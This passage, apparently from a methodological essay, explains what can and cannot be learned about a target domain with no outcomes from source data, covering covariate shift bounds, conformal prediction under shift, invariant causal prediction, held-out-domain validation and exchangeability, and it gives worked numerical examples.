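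The construction for Theorem 1 puts the alternating points in the interval between 0.9 and 1 in the reweighting example. Source outcomes there are all 1, and target outcomes may be all 1 or all 0. Under either labelling, some threshold has few errors in both domains, and shrinking the interval makes λ arbitrarily small. The learner still cannot tell which threshold that is. The theorem covers thresholds and some richer classes, including the linear rules that many classifiers use, and Theorem 2 covers any class of limited complexity on an infinite set of inputs.

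A small distance and a small λ together are sufficient, even without covariate shift. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that the covariate shift assumption is "in a sense irrelevant" in this setting, because it cannot replace either of the other two assumptions and adds nothing when both hold.

### Overlap and sample size

That conclusion about covariate shift depends on whether the source and target inputs overlap. In both proofs they never do, so the assumption places no constraint on the target's outcomes. When every target input also occurs in the source, covariate shift does determine the target's outcomes given inputs.

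Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, a set of lecture slides, gives a simple guarantee of this kind. Let C be the smallest ratio, over all target inputs, of an input's probability in the source to its probability in the target. If each input has one fixed outcome, the same in both domains, then for any rule *h*

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) / C

A mistake on any input adds at most 1/C times as much to the target error rate as to the source error rate. If C is ½ and a rule is wrong about 1 per cent of source cases, it is wrong about at most 2 per cent of target cases. This limit is weak when the source error cannot come close to zero. With a source error of 20 per cent and a C of 0.1, the limit is 200 per cent.

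Overlap therefore makes the covariate shift assumption sufficient for the guarantee, but does not confirm it. In Example 8 every target input occurs in the source and C is 0.1, but the outcomes differ, so the guarantee does not apply. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) notes that analysts can do without overlap if they know the mathematical form of the relation between inputs and outcomes. Someone who knew that the gain rose in a straight line with age could extend the line to people over ninety, but they could not learn this from D's scores either.

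The results of Ben-David and colleagues would change little if every input had a very small probability in both domains. This is consistent with the guarantee just stated, which applies to any particular pair of domains that overlap, because a large enough sample from that pair will include the rare inputs. The theorems concern a sample size fixed in advance for every pair of domains that meets the conditions, and for any fixed size, some pair has inputs too rare to appear.

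Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, show that the difficulty remains even when overlap is good. They assume covariate shift, a C of at least ½, and an analyst who knows a very simple class of rules that contains one with no errors in the target. As Ben-David states the result, for every finite set of |X| possible inputs there is such a class for which no algorithm can achieve an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ if the source cases and target inputs together number fewer than

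√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) |X|)

Suppose each patient's record has 40 yes-or-no answers, so about 1.1 trillion different records are possible. To have a 90 per cent chance of getting the error down to 10 per cent, the analyst would need at least 812,000 patients. With 60 answers, she would need about 830 million. These are worst cases, and an actual medical problem might be much easier. Most of the patients could also be people from the target domain whose outcomes are unknown. Ben-David and Urner point out that data on such patients is often much cheaper to collect than labelled cases.

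It can also help to assume that similar patients usually have the same outcome. The analyst can then give each target patient the outcome of the most similar source patient. Ben-David presents a guarantee for this method under covariate shift and overlap, but its sampling-error term shrinks slowly when there are many inputs. With nine inputs, halving that term would take 1,024 times as many source patients. He warns that the premise is unrealistically optimistic in its strictest form, where patients with different outcomes fall into well-separated clusters.

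### Prediction sets without target outcomes

An analyst who cannot predict target outcomes accurately might still want to state her uncertainty accurately. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible outcomes that is guaranteed to contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent. To decide how large the sets must be, the analyst takes cases with known outcomes, scores how badly the classifier fits each true outcome, and chooses a cutoff so that about 90 per cent of the scores are at or below it. The guarantee holds if these calibration cases come from the same distribution as the new ones.

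Doula (2026) proves in *Conformal Calibration Transfer* that when all the calibration cases come from the source, for instance from a sensor that engineers have since replaced, the guarantee is nearly worthless without further assumptions. Suppose there are K possible outcomes, and a procedure's prediction sets must include the true one with probability at least 1 − α for every possible relation between target inputs and outcomes. In the worst case, the sets then contain at least (1 − α)K outcomes on average. With 100 possible outcomes and a 90 per cent guarantee, that means at least 90 outcomes per set on average.

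The proof uses a world where 100 target outcomes are equally probable whatever the input. A set of 30 outcomes then contains the true one 30 per cent of the time, and sets must average at least 90 outcomes to contain it 90 per cent of the time. If nothing links the source to the target, the same data could also have come from a world where the target outcomes are easy to predict. By the two-worlds argument, the procedure would have to give equally large sets in that world too.

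Doula's own method needs an assumption to avoid this result, which he states openly. He uses unlabelled pairs of images, each pair showing the same scene from both sensors, to convert the labelled source images into the target's format. He then compares the classifier's confidence on the converted images with its confidence on real target images, and enlarges the sets if it is less confident on the real ones. He assumes that this measurable gap in confidence is at least as large, apart from some slack, as the unobserved gap in how well the classifier fits the true outcomes.

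Doula tested 328 combinations of dataset, corruption and conversion method on artificially corrupted photographs and satellite images. Without the correction, the sets fell short of the guarantee by more than one percentage point in 11 combinations, where they contained the true outcome 87.9 per cent of the time on average. The correction restored the guarantee in all 11 and raised the average to 97.8 per cent, but made the sets 1.82 times as large. Doula also checked the assumption and found that in the worst photographic setting the visible gap understated the invisible one by about 4 percentage points. That check required target outcomes, so someone who replaces a sensor and has no labelled images from the new one could not repeat it. He acknowledges that shifts which leave the classifier's confidence unchanged are intrinsically hard to detect without target outcomes.

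### Predicting accuracy from unlabelled inputs

Related research tries to estimate a classifier's accuracy in the target from its behaviour on target inputs alone. One popular method uses the classifier's confidence. If the classifier labels 90 per cent of source cases correctly, the analyst finds the confidence level that 90 per cent of source cases exceed. If only 70 per cent of target cases exceed that level, she predicts an accuracy of 70 per cent. Another method uses how often different classifiers agree. Both methods assume that the relation found in the source between correctness and confidence or agreement also holds in the target.

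In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten such methods on 29 target datasets, using 1,444 trained classifiers. For each dataset, they compared a method's ranking of the classifiers with the ranking by true accuracy. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. They counted a method as effective if the correlation was above 0.7. The table gives results for five of the datasets.

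| Target dataset | Confidence method | Agreement method | Effective methods, of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with artificial corruption (CIFAR-10-C) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| Newly collected photographs (ImageNet-V2) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| Wildlife at new camera sites (iWildCam) | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Faces of blond men (CelebA) | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Chest X-rays of women who are ill (CheXpert) | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

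The failure on blond men is the easiest to understand. Most blond people in the training data were women, so the classifiers learned to treat signs of being male as evidence against blond hair. They were confidently wrong about blond men, so a method that takes confidence as a sign of accuracy was bound to fail. On the chest X-rays, several methods ranked the classifiers in nearly the reverse order of their accuracy.

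Yu and colleagues conclude that current methods cope with synthetic corruption but generally fail on natural shifts, though their figures are more mixed. The confidence and agreement methods were almost perfect on ImageNet-V2, a natural shift, while only two of the ten methods were effective on TinyImageNet-C, a set of synthetic corruptions. Nine were effective on NICO++, a collection of photographs with changed backgrounds. Yu and colleagues suggest that the methods did well there because the backgrounds mostly alter the inputs and have less effect on outcomes given inputs. If so, the methods work where something close to covariate shift holds, and an analyst would need target outcomes to know whether she has such a case. Even then, she could learn from a correct ranking which classifier is best, but not whether it is good enough to use.

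### The parallel with missing data

Statisticians met the same problem earlier in surveys and clinical trials with missing data. They call values missing at random if the chance that a value is missing depends only on what researchers did observe, and missing not at random if it also depends on the missing value. If people with high incomes are reluctant to state them, and nothing else on the form indicates that their incomes are high, incomes are missing not at random.

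The analyst of D can treat her problem as a missing-data problem by listing the participants from A, B and C and the residents of D in one table, with the score column blank for D. The covariate shift assumption is then the assumption that scores are missing at random, meaning that among people with the same inputs, those with blank scores would have the same distribution of scores as those with recorded ones.

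Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, prove that the observed data cannot distinguish the two kinds of missingness. They start from any fitted model in which missingness depends on unseen values, and write it as a product of three factors, where the pattern records which values are missing:

f(seen | pattern) × f(pattern) × f(unseen | seen, pattern)

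The first two factors describe what researchers can observe. The third describes the unseen values, and only the model's assumptions determine it. Molenberghs and colleagues replace this third factor with the distribution of the unseen values, given the seen ones, that the model implies for the whole population. In the new model, values are missing at random. It fits the observed data exactly as well as the old one, because the calculation of fit averages over all possible unseen values, which removes the third factor. But the two models generally make different predictions about the unseen values.

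Statisticians have published tests of whether data are missing at random, but Molenberghs and colleagues explain that such tests are valid only if the alternative model is correct, including its assumptions about unseen values. For example, a statistician might assume that incomes follow a bell curve and treat a shortage of high incomes as evidence that rich people did not answer. If the true distribution is lopsided, the shortage may have nothing to do with who answered.

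One example is a survey taken in Slovenia about four weeks before the plebiscite on independence in December 1990. The government counted people who stayed at home as voting no, so the quantity of interest was the share who would both attend and vote yes. Many respondents answered "don't know" to one or both questions. If all of them meant no, the share was 69.4 per cent, and if all meant yes, it was 90.4 per cent. In one analysis, nine models of the missing answers gave estimates from about 74 to 89 per cent. Four of the models fitted the observed answers perfectly but disagreed sharply about the missing ones.

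The plebiscite then gave the true figure, 88.5 per cent. When Molenberghs and colleagues converted the four perfectly fitting models to their missing-at-random counterparts, every one gave 89.2 per cent. They take this as support for using missing at random as the main analysis. But the agreement among the four is not independent evidence, because all models that fit the observed data perfectly have the same missing-at-random counterpart. The remaining evidence is that the assumption gave an answer close to the truth in one survey, and only the vote itself confirmed that it was close.

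### What target inputs can refute

Target inputs are still worth collecting because they can show that some premises are false. If someone claims that patients in Budapest and Long Beach have the same distribution of age and cholesterol, we can refute that from the two hospitals' records without any information about heart disease. Ben-David and colleagues note that the sample needed to estimate the distance between the two groups depends on the complexity of the class of rules, not on how the patients are distributed.

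The same records can provide evidence against overlap. If a tenth of the patients in Long Beach are over eighty and none of several thousand patients in Budapest is, the source provides almost no information about that tenth. Establishing good overlap for every combination of inputs is harder. According to Ben-David, learning how common each input is in the source relative to the target may take an unrealistically large target sample.

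Target inputs can also sometimes refute label shift, the premise that diseases differ in frequency but have the same symptoms everywhere. Suppose that every patient in both cities has either a cold or flu, and that in the source city 20 per cent of patients with a cold and 60 per cent of patients with flu have a fever. Under label shift, between 20 and 60 per cent of patients in the target city must have a fever, so a share of 75 per cent would refute the premise.

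A fever rate of 45 per cent among the patients would not confirm the assumption. That rate would result if five in eight patients had flu and the symptoms were unchanged, but also if half had flu and the local strain caused a fever in 70 per cent of cases.

The covariate shift assumption cannot be refuted even in this way. It restricts only how outcomes depend on inputs, not the inputs themselves, so it is compatible with any census that D could produce.

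## What comparisons between source domains can and cannot show

An analyst who has outcomes from several sources can check whether the sources agree with one another. With *k* sources, she can test all *k*(*k* − 1)/2 source pairs but none of the *k* pairs that contain the target, because she has no outcomes from it. Ten sources give 45 testable pairs. Adding ten more would raise that number to 190, but she still could not test any pair that contains the target. Her conclusion is about the target, so she needs to know how much she can infer about those pairs from the source pairs.

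### Testing for a shared mechanism

One kind of check asks whether the outcome depends on certain variables in the same way in every source. The best-known version is invariant causal prediction, which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, developed to find the direct causes of an outcome. They assume that some set of variables S* predicts the outcome through one equation that holds in every setting with data:

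y = μ + γx + ε

Here *x* lists the candidate variables, and the coefficients γ are zero for every variable outside S*. The noise ε is independent of the variables in S*. The coefficients and the distribution of the noise must be the same in every setting, but the inputs may have any distribution. The procedure has three steps:

1. For every possible set of candidate variables, test whether an equation that uses only those variables is the same in all settings.
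2. Keep each set that the test does not reject.
3. Report the variables that belong to every set kept.

Peters and colleagues offer two tests for the first step. The first fits the equation to all settings but one, predicts outcomes in the remaining setting, and rejects the set of variables if the errors are larger than chance would explain. The second, which is faster but approximate, fits a single equation to all the data, then compares the mean and variance of the errors in each setting with those in the rest. With ten candidate variables, there are 1,024 sets to test.

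If the test wrongly rejects a true set at most 5 per cent of the time, then with probability at least 95 per cent every reported variable belongs to S*. This is because the reported variables are those common to all the sets the test does not reject, so a variable outside S* can be reported only if the test rejects S*.

One example uses experiments in which biologists deleted genes from yeast. The activity of a gene called YMR321C varied more in the experiments than in ordinary observations, so an equation with no predictors failed the test. Once the equation included the activity of another gene, YPL273W, the difference was no longer significant.

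A set of variables can pass such a test and still give a wrong prediction for the target. Suppose again that the programme gives older people 12 points if they are in good health and 2 points if they are not, and that four in five older people are in good health in each of regions A, B and C. Suppose also that these regions differ in age mix and participation rate. Older participants gain 10 points on average in all three regions, so the set {age, participation} passes, as does {age, participation, health}. The procedure returns the two variables these sets share, age and participation, and both are real causes of the score, as the theorem guarantees. But an analyst who transferred the result using only these two variables would predict 8.4 for region D, where the true figure is 3.6 because few older people there are healthy.

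The theorem covers the settings that supplied data. To apply the equation in D, the analyst must also assume that it holds there. Peters and colleagues exclude settings where something intervenes on the outcome itself, and they think researchers can often verify that no such intervention occurred. That is plausible in a laboratory, where the experimenters know which genes they deleted. In D, the dispute is about whether something has changed how scores respond to the programme.

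### Holding out one source at a time

The other common check treats each source in turn as a stand-in for the target:

1. Set one source aside, such as region C.
2. Fit the predictor, or estimate the effect, using only A and B.
3. Compare its predictions with the outcomes recorded in C.
4. Repeat with A and then B set aside, and summarize the results by their average or by the worst of them.

Machine-learning researchers call this leave-one-domain-out validation, and they use it mainly to choose among models. It is closer to the real task than testing on more people from A, B and C, because the analyst has to predict for a region she did not use. If older people gain 10 points in all three regions, each held-out prediction for them is correct.

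Each comparison is still between source domains. C can serve as the target only because researchers have recorded its outcomes. A good result shows that someone who knew only A and B would have been right about C, but it gives no evidence about whether D, the unobserved target, resembles C in this respect.

### Why disagreement proves more than agreement

If older people in D gain exactly as much as they do in A and in B, then the gains in A and B must be equal. If the trials show that those gains differ, D cannot match both. Disagreement among the sources therefore refutes the premise that the target shares the mechanism with all of them, even though nobody has observed the target's outcomes, but it does not refute the weaker premise that D matches A alone.

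Agreement between source domains, by contrast, does not show that the target domain matches them. If older people gain 10 points in A, B and C, they may gain 10 or 4 in D. Agreement does simplify the problem. Because A, B and C are alike, D matches either all of them or none, so the analyst has one assumption to defend instead of three. In terms of domain discrepancy sets, if A and B differ in how scores arise, the score belongs in Δ_AD or Δ_BD or both, whereas if they do not differ, it belongs in both or in neither.

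*Learning to Test* (2026) applies the two-worlds argument to systems that researchers have observed under some baseline conditions and want to judge under others. If the new conditions fall outside the baseline range often enough, there are two systems that no test on the available data can tell apart, even though the hypothesis being tested is true of only one.

The argument also has a version with distances. Write e_A for the average gain among older people in region A, and likewise for the others. By the triangle inequality,

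|e_A − e_B| ≤ |e_A − e_D| + |e_D − e_B|

If the gain is 10 points in source A and 6 in source B, the two differ by 4 points, so the gain in target D, whatever its value, differs from at least one of them by at least 2 points. In general, the largest difference between the target and any source is at least half the largest difference between any two sources. This holds for any measure of difference that obeys the triangle inequality.

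Source pairs thus set a lower limit on the worst mismatch, but no upper limit. When all the sources agree, the lower limit is zero, which was true anyway. When they disagree, the inequality does not imply that the target lies within their spread, so the gain for older people in D need not be between 6 and 10. D should adopt the programme if its older people would gain more than 5.75 points, because the average gain would then exceed 5 (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 5.75 = 5). The average would be 8.4 if they gained as much as in A and 5.2 if they gained as much as in B, so both results favour adoption. But if they gained 5.5 points, only half a point less than in B, the average would be 4.8 and the programme would not be worth its cost.

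Even the lower limit depends on how precisely the trials measured the gains. If the data are consistent with a difference between A and B of anywhere from 1 to 7 points, the analyst can be confident only that the worst mismatch is at least half a point.

### Three classifiers in two sources

The earlier example from Jalaldoust and colleagues shows how large the unseen mismatch can be. One of its three classifiers uses *W* and ten causes of the outcome, one uses only the causes, and one uses only *Z*. We calculate the error rates from the paper's stated probabilities, and they differ slightly from the rates in its table.

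The *W* classifier is wrong exactly when *W* does not match the hidden disturbance that sometimes flips the outcome. This mismatch occurs in 1 per cent of cases in one source, 2 per cent in the other and 50 per cent in the target, but the paper reports error rates of 1, 4 and 49 per cent. The *Z* classifier can be wrong only in the one case in ten when *Z* copies *W* instead of the outcome, and it is wrong in about half of those cases. Its error rates are therefore about 4.5, 5 and 5 per cent, but the paper reports 3, 5 and 4. These differences do not affect the argument.

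| Classifier | Source 1 | Source 2 | Gap between sources | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *W* classifier | 1% | 2% | 1 point | 50% |
| Causes-only classifier | 20% | 20% | None | 20% |
| *Z* classifier | 4.5% | 5% | 0.5 points | 5% |

An analyst who holds out each source in turn will choose the *W* classifier because it has the lowest average and worst-case error. It still scores highest if she penalizes instability by subtracting the standard deviation of the accuracies from their mean. The *W* classifier then scores 98, the *Z* classifier 95 and the causes-only classifier 80. The *W* classifier's error rates in the sources differ by 1 point, which implies that its error rate in the target differs from one of them by at least half a point. Its error rate in the target actually differs from that in source 1 by 49 points.

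If she insists on strict invariance instead, she will choose the causes-only classifier. She then avoids relying on *W*, which fails in the target, but she makes four times as many errors there as she would with *Z*. None of these rules selects the *Z* classifier, because it is less accurate in the sources than the *W* classifier and less stable than the causes-only one. A much heavier penalty on instability, such as 20 standard deviations instead of one, would select it, but nothing in the source data justifies a penalty that large. The *Z* classifier is preferable because the mechanism behind *Z* is the same in the target, and she cannot learn that from the error rates.

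The gap between 1 and 2 per cent was a hint that *W* is unreliable. If *W* had matched the disturbance 99 per cent of the time in both sources, she would have had no such hint, however many cases she collected.

### What a passed test means in a small sample

She might also miss a real difference between the sources. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, she needs about 2,300 cases from each source to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 1 and 2 per cent. With 500 cases from each, she would detect it only about a quarter of the time. If the test finds no difference, the sources may be alike, or the sample may be too small to show one.

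Comparisons become harder with more sources. If an analyst tests all 45 pairs among ten identical sources at the 5 per cent level, she should expect two or three false alarms. The standard correction divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests, but this raises the number of cases needed to tell a rate of 1 per cent from a rate of 2 per cent to about 5,000 per source. Reporting an interval for each difference, such as "between 0 and 3 points", is better than reporting "no significant difference", because the interval shows which values the data leave open.

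When samples are small, the tests in invariant causal prediction have little power, so more sets of variables survive. Fewer variables then belong to every surviving set, and the procedure may report none. Peters and colleagues rightly present this as caution, because with weak data the procedure reports nothing instead of making false causal claims. But this caution protects only the reported variables. It doesn't protect someone who picks one surviving set and uses its equation in a new place, because a set that is not really invariant survives more easily when data are scarce.

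### Target domains chosen by an adversary

Large samples from the sources would solve the problem of statistical power. In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026) ask what else such samples could achieve if nothing connected the target to the sources. Their motivating case is a diagnostic tool built with data from well-funded hospitals and then used in rural areas that have no data. They let an adversary choose both the sources and the target. An absolute guarantee is then impossible, because however many populations are observed, they could all be identical and the unobserved one very different.

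They therefore define a relative goal. Suppose that some rule in the analyst's class has an error of at most α in every source. She sets a somewhat higher limit β, and the benchmark is the set of rules in her class whose error is at most β in every source. Her classifier succeeds if its error in every target is at most that of the worst benchmark rule there, plus a small allowance. Any benchmark rule meets this standard automatically, so the statistical task is to find one.

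With the three classifiers and a limit of 6 per cent, the sources eliminate the causes-only classifier and leave the other two. Because the *W* classifier remains, the guarantee for the target is an error of at most 50 per cent plus the allowance. The analyst would not know even this figure, since she cannot measure how either remaining classifier performs in the target. Dwork and colleagues accept this consequence. All the remaining classifiers do well in the target if the sources are informative. Otherwise the guarantee is empty, as they think it should be.

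Their main theorems concern the number of source cases that an analyst needs. Let *k* be the number of sources, *d* the VC dimension of the class (a standard measure of its complexity) and δ the permitted chance of failure. In the worst case, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the number is proportional to

β/(β − α)² × k(d + log(1/δ))

The analyst may therefore need a large sample from every source. This is true even when only one rule survives and that rule is perfect in the target, because she still has to find it. It is also true when she has some labelled cases from the target, but too few to learn from by themselves.

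She needs fewer cases if a rule may fail in a small share γ of the sources and still count as a survivor, because 1/γ then replaces the factor *k*. With 1,000 hospitals and a tolerance of 1 per cent, she needs roughly a tenth as many. But the benchmark then contains more rules, and the worst of them may do worse in the target. Dwork and colleagues describe this choice as a kind of optimism, suited to someone who thinks that a few of the observed hospitals are anomalous and that the rest are informative about unobserved places.

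### Choosing among models by source performance

Researchers usually choose a model for an unseen domain by its performance in the source domains. In *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) use another two-worlds argument to prove that no such rule is always right. If two models disagree about an input, one possible target contains only that input with the outcome the first model predicts, and another contains only that input with the outcome the second predicts. These targets are artificial, and Liu and colleagues stress that source performance may still be useful when the differences between domains have some structure.

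Their experiments give an idea of how useful this is. They trained image classifiers 540 times on three benchmarks, withholding one domain as the target each time, and saved 51 versions of the model during each run. The table shows the average accuracy of the version with the highest source accuracy. The last column shows how closely rankings by source accuracy match rankings by target accuracy among versions within half a percentage point of the best source accuracy. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

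| Benchmark | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Rank correlation among near-best versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household objects in different styles (OfficeHome) | 76% | 61% | −0.045 |
| Photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches (PACS) | 94% | 81% | 0.138 |
| Wildlife at different camera sites (TerraIncognita) | 84% | 43% | 0.065 |

Source accuracy was a poor guide to the level of target accuracy, especially for the wildlife cameras, and it barely helped to rank the best candidates. The low correlations are weaker evidence against it than they appear, because they come from models whose source accuracies hardly differ. Selecting by source accuracy did exclude bad models. When Liu and colleagues ignored it on OfficeHome and chose the version whose confidence best matched its accuracy, they usually got the model as it was before any training, which classified about 2 or 3 per cent of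 target images correctly.

They also state a condition under which a source ranking carries over to the target. The difference between two models in the sources, converted to the target's scale, must exceed the largest difference in the target that the source results leave unexplained. This fits the data, where large differences are more likely to carry over than small ones. But the unexplained difference depends on the unobserved target, so the analyst cannot check the condition before choosing a model.

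In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, Zaveri (2026) tested whether held-out sources are better for selecting a model than ordinary validation, which tests a model on further cases from the sources used to train it. He designed a selection rule on two image benchmarks and fixed it before looking at two others, a safeguard that such studies often lack. For each target, he had 64 configurations of a model's training settings. The rule kept the 16 that did best in ordinary validation, then ranked them by their mean accuracy across held-out sources minus the standard deviation and chose the highest.

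Across 14 new targets, the rule improved accuracy by an average of 0.097 percentage points over ordinary validation, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.685 to 0.960. It raised accuracy in five targets and lowered it in nine, with results ranging from a gain of 2.7 points at one camera site to a loss of 4.3 points in one model of car. In all 14 cases, the rule chose a configuration with a better held-out score in the sources than the alternative, as Zaveri designed it to, but in most targets this did not improve accuracy.

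Zaveri does not claim that held-out validation is useless or that the two methods are equivalent, and his interval includes a modest benefit. He also points out that a held-out test changes the training as well as the test, because each trial model learns from one source fewer than the final model does. In a smaller experiment with two training methods and two benchmarks, Liu and colleagues found no clear difference in target accuracy between selection by held-out sources and their own rule based on ordinary validation. But the gap between the models' confidence and their accuracy in the target was 2.8 percentage points smaller with held-out selection.

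Both studies suggest that source performance can separate good models from bad ones but is a poor guide to choosing among the good ones. On the two benchmarks that Zaveri used for design, rankings of all 64 configurations by ordinary validation correlated with rankings by target accuracy at 0.81 and 0.94. These correlations are high, but he could calculate them only because the benchmarks include target outcomes. An analyst who cites them to support her own choice assumes that her target behaves like the benchmark targets. Zaveri's results give some reason to doubt this assumption. He held out each of four datasets in turn and applied the selection rule that had done best on the other three. The chosen rule gained about 0.2 points on two of the held-out datasets and lost 0.3 and 1.9 points on the other two.

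### What survival is worth

Defenders of source comparisons can accept all of this and reply that it sets the wrong standard. Tests eliminate rival hypotheses and rarely prove that one is true, but a hypothesis that has survived many varied tests is better supported than one that nobody has tested.

The formal results support much of this reply. In the theory of Peters and colleagues, each additional setting can only shrink the collection of equations that fit, and the collection shrinks further when the settings differ more. Suppose that only half of the older people in region B were in good health. They would gain 7 points on average instead of 10, and with enough data the set {age, participation} would fail the test. The set that includes health would still pass, and an analyst who reweighted by health would get the right answer for D. Now suppose that researchers added a third source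 in which *W* matched the disturbance only 90 per cent of the time. The *W* classifier would have an error of 10 per cent there, above the limit of 6, so the researchers would reject it. If the *Z* classifier's error stayed near 5 per cent, it would be the only classifier left.

In both examples, the new source helped because it differed from the earlier ones. Ten regions with the same share of healthy older people would rule out no more rivals than two would, even though the analyst could report 45 passed pairwise tests. The number of agreeing pairs is therefore a poor measure of the evidence. It matters more whether the sources differ in ways that would have exposed a false premise.

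Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2024) prove in *Transportable Representations for Domain Generalization* that certain invariances in the source data provide a sound and complete criterion for classifiers that generalize, even when the analyst does not know the causal graph. Such a criterion still needs a premise that connects the target to the sources. Given that premise, comparisons between sources can show which relations it should cover.

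An example with invented probabilities shows how strong the defenders' reply is. Before the trials, an analyst gives a probability of 0.4 to the gain among older people being the same in every region, including D, 0.4 to it varying from region to region, and 0.2 to it being the same in A, B and C but different in D. Suppose the trials in A, B and C are certain to agree if those three regions share the same gain, but have only a one in ten chance of agreeing if gains vary. The trials agree. The probability that all four regions share the same gain rises from 0.4 to about 0.63, so the agreement is evidence for the premise she needs. It rises because agreement was unlikely if gains vary, and the probability of that hypothesis falls to about 0.06.

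But the probability that D is the exception rises too, from 0.2 to about 0.31. A common gain was twice as probable as an exceptional D before the trials, and still is. No further source could change that ratio, because the two hypotheses make the same predictions about every region except D. To give the exception a low probability, the analyst needs a reason from outside the comparisons, such as grounds for treating the regions as exchangeable, so that D is no more likely than A, B or C to be the exception.

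## When the target may be treated as one more draw from the same pool

Domains are exchangeable if their joint probability does not depend on their order. An analyst who treats regions A, B, C and D as exchangeable could shuffle their names without changing any of her expectations. She may still expect the regions to differ a lot, but she has no more reason to expect trouble in D than in A, B or C.

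That judgement changes the example with invented probabilities, where the analyst gave a probability of 0.2 to D alone being exceptional. If she regards the regions as exchangeable, she has to divide the 0.2 equally among the four regions, so an exceptional D gets 0.05. The trials in A, B and C agree, which rules out a lone exception in any of those three. The probability of a common gain then rises from 0.4 to about 0.82, and the probability that D is the exception is about 0.10 instead of 0.31. A common gain is now eight times as probable as an exceptional D, and with nineteen agreeing sources it would be forty times as probable, because a lone exception would probably have turned up among the sources.

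### Two calculations

Suppose there are N sources and one target, and give each domain a score for how badly things go there, such as the error rate of a particular classifier. At most one domain can be strictly worse than all the others, so the N + 1 probabilities of being that domain add up to at most 1. Exchangeability makes them equal. Therefore

P(the target is worse than all N sources) ≤ 1/(N + 1)

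With 19 sources this is 5 per cent. The argument needs no assumption about how much the domains vary or how their scores are distributed. Conformal prediction applies the same argument to individual cases instead of whole domains.

A second calculation needs the stronger premise that the domains are independent draws from one pool. Suppose that a classifier fails, by some agreed standard, in a share *p* of the domains in the pool. The chance that it passes in ten sources out of ten is (1 − p)¹⁰, which falls below 5 per cent once *p* exceeds about 0.26. After ten passes, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is therefore

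1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

| Number of sources | Greatest chance that the target is worse than all of them | Upper limit on the failure rate if no source failed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 63% |
| 10 | 9% | 26% |
| 19 | 5% | 15% |
| 59 | 1.7% | 5% |

A diagnostic system that has not failed in any of ten hospitals could still fail at a rate of one hospital in four.

The figures in the middle column are averages over all the ways the sources and the target might turn out, not probabilities for a particular target given the source results. If a classifier fails in half of all hospitals, it will pass in all ten source hospitals only once in 1,024 times, but when it does, it will still fail in the next hospital half the time. The guarantee holds because such misleading runs are rare, though an analyst who gets one has no way to notice.

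Both calculations assume that she fixed the classifier before looking at these sources. Suppose she tries 1,000 classifiers that each fail in half of all domains. On average, about one will pass in all ten sources by luck. Searching among classifiers therefore requires more sources, as Dwork and colleagues explain when they contrast their adversary with a setting where domains are drawn at random from a distribution over domains. An absolute guarantee is attainable in that setting but impossible against the adversary. Earlier work by Dwork, Hu and Shao gives the number of sources needed, which depends on the domain shattering dimension, a measure of the class of rules.

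There may also be fewer independent draws than hospitals. If the ten hospitals belong to two chains, each with its own make of scanner, and failure depends only on the scanner, then the analyst has two draws instead of ten. With two draws, the upper limit on the failure rate is 78 per cent.

### Observed and unobserved shifts in 680 replications

Whether real populations differ in the haphazard way these calculations assume is partly an empirical question. Ying Jin, Naoki Egami and Dominik Rothenhäusler investigated it in *Beyond Reweighting*, a 2024 preprint published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2025. Their data come from two projects, Many Labs 1 and the Pipeline project, in which research groups around the world ran the same social-science experiments. The data cover 680 studies, each testing one of 25 hypotheses at one of 65 sites.

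Jin and colleagues took pairs of sites that had tested the same hypothesis, treated one as the source and the other as the target, and predicted the target's estimate from the source data and the target's covariates. They began with three standard kinds of 95 per cent interval. For the first, they assumed that the two populations were identical. For the other two, they adjusted for covariate shift, using either a doubly robust estimator, which combines an outcome model with weights, or entropy balancing, which chooses weights that make the source's covariates match the target's.

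All three kinds of interval contained the target estimate less often than they should have, and reweighting did not reliably bring the source estimate closer to the target's. The adjusted intervals would have had the right coverage if the source and target had differed only in the measured covariates, so unmeasured differences must have been common, even between groups that were trying to run the same experiment.

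To measure those differences, Jin and colleagues split the gap between two populations into a covariate part and a conditional part. Suppose region A has equal numbers of younger and older people, so its average gain is 6 points, and the true average in D is 3.6. Reweighting A to match D's age mix raises A's average from 6 to 8.4, so the covariate part is +2.4 points. The conditional part is the remaining difference, 3.6 − 8.4 = −4.8 points.

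Raw sizes like these depend on the units of the outcome, so the study standardizes both parts. It divides the conditional part by *s*, the standard deviation in the source of whatever the covariates leave unexplained. For the covariates it uses

t = √[(1/L) Σ (difference in means / standard deviation in the source)²]

where the sum runs over the L covariates. In most pairs of sites, *t* was at least as large as the standardized conditional shift, and pairs with a larger *t* tended to have a larger conditional shift too. The pattern appeared both among American sites and between American and foreign ones. It did not appear with measures that depended on units or were numerically unstable.

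If the relation also holds for a new target, the analyst can use it to put an interval around her prediction:

reweighted estimate ± t × s

Suppose age is the only covariate, and 80 per cent of people in D are older, compared with 50 per cent in A. Then *t* is (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.6. If *s* is 10 points, the interval runs from 2.4 to 14.4. It contains the true average whether older people in D would gain 10 points or 4. But it also contains 5, the smallest gain that would make the programme worthwhile, so the authorities would still not know whether to adopt it.

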